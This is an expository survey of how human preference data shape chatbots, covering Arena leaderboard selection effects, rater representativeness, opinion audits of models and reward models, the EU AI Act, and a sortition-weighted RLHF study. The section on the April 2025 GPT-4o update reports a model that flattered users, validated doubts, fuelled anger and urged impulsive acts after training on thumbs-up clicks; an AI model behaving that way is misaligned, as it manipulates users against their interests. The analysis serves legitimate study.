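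"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish the score of its highest-scoring version and keep the rest hidden. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate a model's quality, even if every version is identical. If random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $s$ points, the best of 10 identical versions will score about $1.5s$ too high on average, and the best of 27 about $2s$.

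Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. These margins imply that $s$ is about 10, so the best of 27 copies would gain about 20 points by luck.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the two scores differ by no more than the expected noise, but a company that picks its best score benefits from that noise. LMArena's argument about the size of the benefit is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and the result depends on how much they assumed the versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new visitors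 vote. Some of the gain may also be real, because testing different versions helps a company find one that visitors like.

They also disagree about who receives the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it, Google 19.2%, and all fully open-source models together 8.9%. LMArena replies that open models account for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since LMArena also counts models such as Llama, whose developers release the weights but not everything used to make them. Singh and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of model add up to 38.6%.

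The finding most relevant to reusing data comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of example conversations. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which GPT-4o judges the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
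|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena prompts but did not improve general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. LMArena points out that no people voted in this test, so the result doesn't show that a model's Arena score would rise by a similar amount. MMLU is also a weak comparison, because conversations that teach a model to please people needn't make it better at multiple-choice questions. A stronger test would have had a different group of users judge the three versions. Still, the experiment shows how much a model can gain on one kind of prompt when its training data come from the same source.

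LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that any company may test several versions. When a company has tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena will label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. It did not agree to publish the scores of versions that companies never release, which was one of the paper's main recommendations.

### Thumbs-up buttons and the GPT-4o update

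Ratings collected inside a product come from its users asking their own questions, so they should suit that product better than votes from a leaderboard. But few users give ratings, and those who do usually give their immediate reaction.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode is therefore good evidence that the clicks contributed to the sycophancy,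 but it doesn't show how much.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks it had used in training, so it was unlikely to notice that the clicks were misleading. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

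#### Who clicks

Users rarely rate an assistant's responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns.

Such a small group can easily misrepresent the rest. Suppose that 10% of users love a flattering answer and click thumbs-up 5% of the time, while the other 90% mildly dislike it and click thumbs-down 0.5% of the time. The share of clicks in favour is

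$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.005} \approx 0.53$$

The answer appears to have majority support even though nine users in ten dislike it. To correct this by weighting, the company would have to know how likely users with each opinion are to click, but it doesn't know the opinions of users who never click.

The design of the feedback form also affects who responds and what they report. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback features and concluded that the features encourage quick, individual comments on performance and discourage discussion between users. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but the researchers recruited them through social media, technical forums and Prolific, so these figures may not describe the people who give feedback in ChatGPT. *Designing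 the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found, in tests with eBay users and staff, that feedback forms often failed to explain how users themselves would benefit. People who respond anyway may be unusually pleased, annoyed or public-spirited.

#### Approval in the moment

A user who asks whether to resign can give the answer a thumbs-up long before learning whether the advice was good. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking users again a month later would give better evidence about the advice, though many would not reply.

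Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of each follow-up message. It found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had clicks. The labels matched human judgement 75% of the time. Most of the feeling was negative, so developers would learn more about failures than successes. They would still miss subtle errors in answers that users were happy with.

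Training on such reactions has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Some feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this correction might suggest vegan pasta to everyone. The researchers used another language model to remove such cases. This works well for recipes but is harder to justify when a user objects to an answer on religious grounds.

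After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for people who want to give direct feedback. That should catch some problems sooner, but the feedback would come from another group of volunteers.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The best public data on use come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify about a million messages, so that no researcher read them. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming only 4.2%. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

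The users have changed too. Among active users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with masculine names fell from about 80% soon after ChatGPT's launch to 48% by June 2025. People under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than a billion and reports that the over-35s' share of messages has risen in nearly every country. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that people under 35 still sent the most. These figures exclude business accounts and children, rely on names and self-reported ages, and cover only ChatGPT. For Anthropic's Claude, Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations.

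A different mix of topics can reverse a ranking even if nobody's preferences change. Mathematics and coding made up about 17% of English prompts on the Arena in mid-2025, compared with about 5% on ChatGPT, by Caoui's figures. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of technical comparisons and 47% of the others. Its overall win rate is

$$0.17 \times 0.70 + 0.83 \times 0.47 \approx 0.51$$

with the Arena's mix and

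$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.47 \approx 0.48$$

with ChatGPT's. A developer can correct for this by weighting topics, as Caoui does when estimating how much users have gained from better models. The correction assumes that Arena visitors judge a recipe or a cover letter as ChatGPT's users would.

Rare topics may also deserve more ratings than their share of messages would give them. Only 1.9% of messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample concerned relationships and personal reflection, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with the same mix of topics would contain about 190 on this one. But at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had not made deeply personal advice a priority and now needed to treat it with great care.

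### Languages and regions

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. PRISM and HH contain only English, and Community Alignment, which was designed to be multilingual, includes Portuguese but not Spanish or Arabic.

Some of what a model learns from English ratings transfers to other languages. In an early study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang compared open models before and after post-training. Performance improved in several languages besides English, but the gap between American English and the English of India and Nigeria widened, so people who shared a language with the raters did not all benefit equally.

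*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to train language models in another. In the best cases, people preferred the resulting models to the originals more than 70% of the time. The tasks were summarization and open-ended dialogue, where accuracy and clarity matter in any language. *M-RewardBench* (2024), however, tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they did worse outside English. Their preferences could also change substantially when the same material appeared in another language.

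Both results concern whether a reward model can recognise a good answer in a new language. They provide little evidence on whether speakers of that language want a different answer. Zhang and colleagues found similar average preferences in five countries, but mostly for everyday requests. A developer might reasonably use English ratings to train a model to write packing lists in Portuguese, but should be much more reluctant to use them for advice on divorce.

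### Documents that record the setting

A developer can judge whether a dataset suits a new use only if its creators recorded how they made it. In 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, a list of questions for creators to answer about why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets the same year. These describe the variety of language (Nigerian English, for example, rather than just English), the people who produced the text, the situation in which they communicated, and the people who labelled it.

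PRISM comes with a data statement. Both formats predate the widespread use of preference data, so dataset creators should also report which models generated the candidate answers, the exact instructions to raters, the interface, the pay, and whether raters were judging answers to their own questions.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. Providers have to examine where the data came from, how people labelled them, what they are supposed to measure and what is missing.

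This is close to "representative" in the sense of matching a model's real users and uses. The Act doesn't specify how close the match must be or list attributes that every dataset must cover.

Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges interpret the law. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. A mental-health assistant sold in the EU would normally be covered if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. An assistant for judges would usually be covered too, but one that explains leases to tenants probably would not.

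Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

### Questions to ask before reusing a dataset

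- Who will use the model, and which of those people are scarce in the rater pool or missing from it?
- What will they ask? If the dataset covers the right topics in the wrong proportions, weighting the topics may be enough. If it has nothing on a topic, the developer needs new ratings.
- Does the right answer depend on the country or the date? Old or foreign ratings on law, medicine and public services may favour answers that are now wrong.
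- Did the raters work in the users' language, or has someone translated the text since? A translation can preserve the facts and still change how warm or rude an answer sounds.
- Why did the raters take part, and who stayed silent?
- Did they judge the answers before or after learning how the advice turned out?
- Which models wrote the candidate answers, and would the new model ever give similar ones?
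- Does a reward model trained on the dataset predict the choices of the intended users? A developer can ask 400 of them for one comparison each, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the reward model is right 72% of the time on the original raters and 55% on the new ones, the developer should collect more data from the new setting before training on the old.

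## Audits of trained models: whose opinions they reflect

Most commercial models are trained on preference data that only the companies that make them can inspect. Researchers can still give the finished models opinion-poll questions that thousands of people have already answered, then compare the answers. This shows which groups a model answers most like, but it is a poor guide to who rated its training data.

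### From poll answers to a distance

Suppose a poll includes the question "How important is religion in your life?" with four possible answers. Researchers put the same question to a model and record the probability it gives each answer, or ask it many times and count how often it gives each one. They then compare the result with how each group of people answered.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where moving answers two steps along the scale costs twice as much as moving them one step. For $N$ answers in order, the distance and the resulting similarity score are

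$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \big|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\big| \qquad\qquad \text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

Here $F_P(k)$ is the share of distribution $P$ that falls on the first $k$ answers. The similarity runs from 0 to 1, and researchers average it over all the questions. With invented figures:

| | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
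| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | |
| Religious group | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.63 |
| Secular group | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0.97 |

The religious group's running totals are 50%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 10%, 30% and 60%. The gaps add up to 1.1, and $1 - 1.1/3 \approx 0.63$.

A model that picked answers at random, giving each a 25% chance, would score 0.80 with both groups. A high score may therefore reflect only how scattered a model's answers are. Scattered answers also score highest with the group whose members disagree most, so a ranking of groups needs careful interpretation too.

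### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups. Every group was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

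The models that had only gone through pre-training were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. These are some of the scores for a pre-trained OpenAI model, davinci, and a later feedback-trained one:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
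| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The newer model's opinions were further from those of every group, including liberals and the well-off, though the shift was smaller for these two groups. The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while people in any group disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which exaggerates his support among Democrats.

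Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They used a different measure, one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

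This measure ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a group says religion is "very" important, a model that always says "somewhat" gets the same score as one that always says "not at all".

The Anthropic model tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and parts of Europe and South America. Asking it questions in Russian didn't bring its answers closer to those of Russians. Telling it to answer as a Russian brought them closer, but only crudely. With that instruction, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, whereas about 31% of Russians do.

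Current models are much better at this kind of imitation. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 cases where a group's answers really differed from the national figure. The models' estimates stayed at the national figure in 14% to 20% of these cases. In the rest, they differed from it in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time. If a current model sounds like one group by default, ignorance of other groups does not fully explain it.

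### Newer models and European opinion

The default lean has persisted in newer models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models answered more like richer and more educated people and people in Western Europe. Similarity also varied with occupation and religion. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in similarity as 15 social and demographic traits together, and the two combined explained considerably more than either alone.

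Each model was asked each question 20 times, and its most common answer was kept. On the questions that every model answered, the similarity scores ran from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The higher score doesn't establish that Claude shares more people's values, because a single answer near the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone's.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer about 21% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for DeepSeek V4. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison has the least data on some subjects where groups might differ most.

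### Audits of reward models

Reward models learn directly from preference data, so they should reflect the raters' opinions more clearly than a finished chatbot does. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into a share for each answer. These shares most closely matched the responses of Southerners with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high for similarity, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. The rankings were largely similar across the reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

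This result is nearly the opposite of the one for OpenAI's chat models, which leaned toward the opinions of educated, well-off people. The two studies tested different models, so both results can be right. The way similarity is calculated may also contribute to the difference, since a reward model that scores all answers almost equally will look closest to the groups whose members disagree most with one another.

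Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of the group to the prompt. The description had almost no effect, and most models did better without it. Elle gathered most of these data in 2024, so the steering result may not hold for newer reward models.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's actual choices between answers in PRISM, instead of poll questions, to measure how often nine reward models agreed with raters from each group. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points across the models, while the gap between genders never exceeded 6. But PRISM has few raters from some religions, and the gap between the highest and lowest of ten noisy agreement rates will be large even by chance. For one reward model, a 10-point gap between religions was not statistically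 significant.

In a second test, language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each group, and reward models scored the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher than those written as a follower of any religion, and answers written as a non-binary person scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. These scores partly reflect how well the language model imitates each group, so a poor imitation of a Buddhist could score low even if the reward model isn't biased against Buddhism.

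*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing only the person described in the prompt. It found that a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, systematically scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Similar gaps may be smaller in more capable reward models. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found differences between groups in all eight reward models it tested, but the differences were smaller in the two that led a standard ranking.

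#### What repair achieved

Li and colleagues also propose a fix called FaRM. It retrains the reward model to give equal scores to paired answers written from two groups' viewpoints, with a penalty for drifting from its original settings. In a Llama-based reward model, the average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But the model's score on difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 84.9 to 73.9, and its safety score fell from 92.7 to 87.5.

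Some of the narrowing may come from this loss of quality, since a reward model that guessed at random would agree equally with everyone. Giving two groups' answers the same score also doesn't teach the model what either group wants. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead imposes fairness constraints while the reward model learns from preference data.

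### Does a model's lean reveal its raters?

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. They warned that this resemblance doesn't identify the raters behind OpenAI's products, because the company hasn't published who they were.

Their own results give further reasons for doubt. The InstructGPT project had almost no raters over 65, and OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched the opinions of over-65s poorly. But so did the models that had never learned from raters at all. Bangladeshis were also one of the largest groups in OpenAI's survey of those contractors, and Bangladesh is mostly Muslim, yet Muslims were not among the groups closest to the feedback-trained models. (The Muslims in OpinionQA are American, so this is only a hint.)

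Li and colleagues suggest that reward models favour answers from Asia because many raters live there. In the same results, however, answers written as an Asian person scored lower than those written as a white, Black or Hispanic person. Li and colleagues had no records of who the raters were, so they couldn't test their explanation.

#### The same ratings on different base models

A model can keep a bias from pre-training even when the ratings are perfectly neutral, because RLHF only adjusts the odds that the starting model already gives to each answer. If the starting model favours a secular reply to a grieving user over a religious one by nine to one, and the raters are evenly split, the two replies get equal scores and the ideal trained model still favours the secular reply by nine to one.

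The reward model usually begins as a language model, so pre-training can influence the trained model a second time, through the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before any preference training.

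They then trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even with that many, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

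This experiment is the strongest evidence against inferring raters' views from a model's values, because the same ratings produced different values in the Llama and Gemma versions. The ratings did pull the two versions closer together, though. The experiment covers one-word answers and mainly one pair of values, so we can't tell from it how much of a chatbot's politics comes from pre-training.

#### Before and after preference training

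Comparisons of models before and after training on human feedback give mixed results. The groups that OpenAI's models most resembled changed, but AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its pre-trained relatives. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Their model's raters roughly matched the US census, but a lean towards American opinion could be explained equally well by the raters or by the mostly English pre-training text.

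*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes post-training as decisive in shaping the worldview a model expresses. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four small models diverged from the same demographic groups of raters when labelling harmful posts, and they suspect that pre-training text is the cause. But all four models had already been through post-training, so the shared pattern can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training.

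Written rules and refusals can also change a model's opinions even when the raters stay the same. In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, for example, the model's poll answers moved away from those of every political group, probably because it took sides less often. But the rules don't always have the intended effect. Some of the principles behind the model that Durmus and colleagues tested encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, yet its answers were still closest to those of Americans and people in similar countries.

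A lean toward one group's opinions in a model's answers is a good reason to ask the developer who its raters were. To find out whether the raters caused the lean, researchers have to keep the base model and the rules fixed and change only the raters.

### Matching each answer but not the person

A model can match a group's overall answers to every question and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose a poll asks people whether religion is important to them and whether they would want a religious reply when grieving, and half say yes to each.

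| Religion is important | Wants a religious reply | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 25% |
| No | No | 45% | 25% |

The model gets a perfect similarity score on both questions because half of its answers to each are also yes. But half of its simulated believers don't want a religious reply, compared with a tenth of the real ones. Statisticians call the totals for each question marginal distributions and the full table of combined answers a joint distribution.

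Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to test how well a model matches people's answers to single questions and the correlations between answers to different questions. They steered a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, towards ten groups, either by telling it which group to imitate or by using versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts aimed at each group. The fine-tuned versions came closer to people on single questions but did slightly worse on the correlations, where neither method did well. The pattern of correlations between questions had a correlation with the human pattern of 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.09 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample.

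Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations across the averages of ten groups, because the model answered each question separately and never produced a complete set of answers for one respondent. Their test therefore checks whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, which is a looser requirement than the one in the table. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses the lack of complete sets of answers by training a model on full questionnaires, so that it predicts each answer from the person's earlier ones.

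Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) built artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from real people's answers, which removes any relationship between a respondent's answers to different questions. These artificial respondents still scored higher than the median language model on a measure of answer profiles.

### Poll answers and real conversations

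Santurkar and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask chatbots, and they acknowledge that the lean they found might not appear in ordinary conversation. The feedback-trained models they tested refused as few as 1% to 2% of the questions, even though developers train such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

Some evidence suggests that a direct question can capture what guides a model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that when the best models stated the probability of an event, that one answer contained over 90% of the predictive information in a much larger set of responses. The answer was much less informative for weak models. The finding may not extend to opinions, such as views on marriage, which a model may have learned not to state.

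Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the advice that models give. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and caring for parents, for users from ten countries. Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey responses from the user's country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found with everyday requests, where models' answers favoured secular and self-expression values.

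The direction of the gap means more than its size, because the gap is a rating of advice on one topic, such as an arranged marriage, minus a national average on a survey question about another, such as whether divorce is justifiable. The two judges' ratings also correlated at only 0.58. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in training text. But Japan's survey answers were the most individualist of the ten countries, so advice that hardly varied between countries could produce the same reversal.

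The models' lean toward individualism also varied by subject. All three encouraged independence in marriage but tended to advise caution when a user wanted to challenge a manager. In the manager case, their advice was more deferential than the survey answers, so a single individualism score would misrepresent a model's advice about work.

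## Training experiments that change who supplies the ratings

Few researchers have changed only the people who supply the ratings and compared the results. PRISM's records of its raters make such experiments possible, and its creators ran a simple version that needed no training.

### Letting a few people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when only some people choose among PRISM's 21 models. They drew a group of raters at random, found the model with the highest average score from that group, and worked out how well this model would suit everyone else. They did this for seven kinds of group. Four consisted of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, and the other three consisted of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. They ran the experiment once with Americans and once with Britons.

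Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Groups drawn from one part of the population also tended to choose badly for the rest. For example, samples of 100 American men chose models that served Americans as a whole worse than those chosen by representative samples of the same size.

One result seems to go the other way. Samples of 100 white Americans appeared to serve the whole population better than representative samples of 100, but they left non-white people worse off. Sampling error alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that white people make up 70% of the population and prefer model A to model B by 4 points on average, while everyone else prefers B by 2 points. Across the population, A leads by $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 2 = 2.2$ points. If individual preferences within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the chances of picking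 A are:

| Who chooses | Expected lead for A | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 representative people | 2.2 points | 61% |
| 100 representative people | 2.2 points | 81% |
| 100 white people | 4 points | 95% |

Using the white sample more reliably selects the model with the higher overall average because it leaves out the people who disagree. It also gives those people the model they like less 95% of the time. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the unrepresentative sample was better.

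PRISM's representative American sample has about 230 people, so a group of 100 is a large part of the population it chooses for. A group of that size would probably do somewhat worse at choosing for a country of millions.

The choice of group also matters less than one might hope, because no model suited most people. Among Americans, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of coming top when someone compared it with three others, against 25% if they picked at random. Its chance would be lower if they compared it with all 20 rivals at once.

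### Drawing a panel by lot

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on the choices of different PRISM raters. Their method, DemPO, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which often choose members by lot (sortition).

DemPO starts by using quotas to select a panel of raters that resembles US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group with 20% of adults would get between 18% and 22% of the seats. The quotas apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of Catholics but no Catholic women. The largest panel that PRISM's raters could fill under these rules had 145 members.

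Many panels meet the quotas, so a lottery then picks one. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets each panel's odds. It maximizes the smallest chance any rater has of getting a seat, then the second smallest, and so on. Raters who match on all seven characteristics get the same chance.

A rater's inclusion probability $\pi_i$ is the total probability of all the panels that include them. Suppose a pool has eight secular raters and two religious ones, and a panel of four needs two of each. Both religious raters sit on every panel, so their inclusion probability is 1. The eight secular raters share two seats, so theirs is 0.25. Each religious rater counts four times as much as each secular one, the same ratio ordinary survey weighting would give.

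Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. "Hard Panel" training draws one panel and discards everyone else's ratings. "Soft Panel" training keeps all the ratings and weights each rater by their inclusion probability. If $L_i$ is the average DPO loss on rater $i$'s comparisons and $k$ is the size of the panel $S$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in S} L_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

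Using each person's average loss stops people who made many comparisons from having extra influence. Rater $i$ appears in the left-hand sum with probability $\pi_i$, so the average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$ over the lottery equals $\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$.

### How the panel did

The team turned PRISM's scores into pairs, counting any difference in score between two answers as a preference. They trained Llama models of three sizes that had not been post-trained. For comparison, they trained models on all of PRISM without weighting the data and on PRISM's own representative American sample.

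To test the results, they used the constitution from Anthropic's experiment with the American public. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of its 75 clauses and ranked the models' answers to every question five times, in a new random order each time. These are the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Pairs | Raters | Average uses of each pair in training | Comparisons won against the other four models |
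|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 5,737 | 145 | 20 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's American sample | 9,541 | 230 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Everyone, weighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 50.1% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 48.2% |
| None | 0 | 0 | n/a | 37.2% |

In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained on the panel's data beat the model trained on all the unweighted data 61.8% of the time. The model trained on all the data with weights won only 52.0% of comparisons against the same unweighted model. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

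### Why the panel's win doesn't settle the question

The panel beat the whole dataset with a tenth of the data, but representativeness doesn't explain most of its lead. The weighted pool aims at the same mix of people as the panel and has ten times as many comparisons, so if representativeness were the reason for the panel's success, the pool should have done about as well. It did only slightly better than no weighting at all. Most of the panel's lead must therefore come from something else, which weakens the result as support for putting representativeness before volume.

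Repetition is one possible explanation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the pairs in the smaller datasets were reused more often. The order of the models in the table fits the number of repetitions at least as well as it fits representativeness. The models started with no post-training, so they were partly learning how to hold a conversation, and repeated training on a small set may have helped with that.

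Sana and colleagues checked a related possibility, that the models trained on smaller datasets had changed more. The panel's model had moved about 15% further from its starting point than the model trained on everyone, and the American sample's model about 21% further. When the team shortened training to match the distances, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little. Distance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the shortened run still used each of the panel's pairs about 12 times.

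The panel's result may also be due to chance. The team drew only one panel for the main experiment, and its members may have been unusually careful or had unusually useful conversations. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, covers variation in the rankings but not the variation from drawing a different panel.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American study, and 27 came from the British one. Yet on a test of rules that Americans wrote, the panel's model beat the model trained on PRISM's American sample in 57.6% of comparisons. Perhaps religion and education matter more than nationality for these rules. An explanation unrelated to representation would fit the result equally well.

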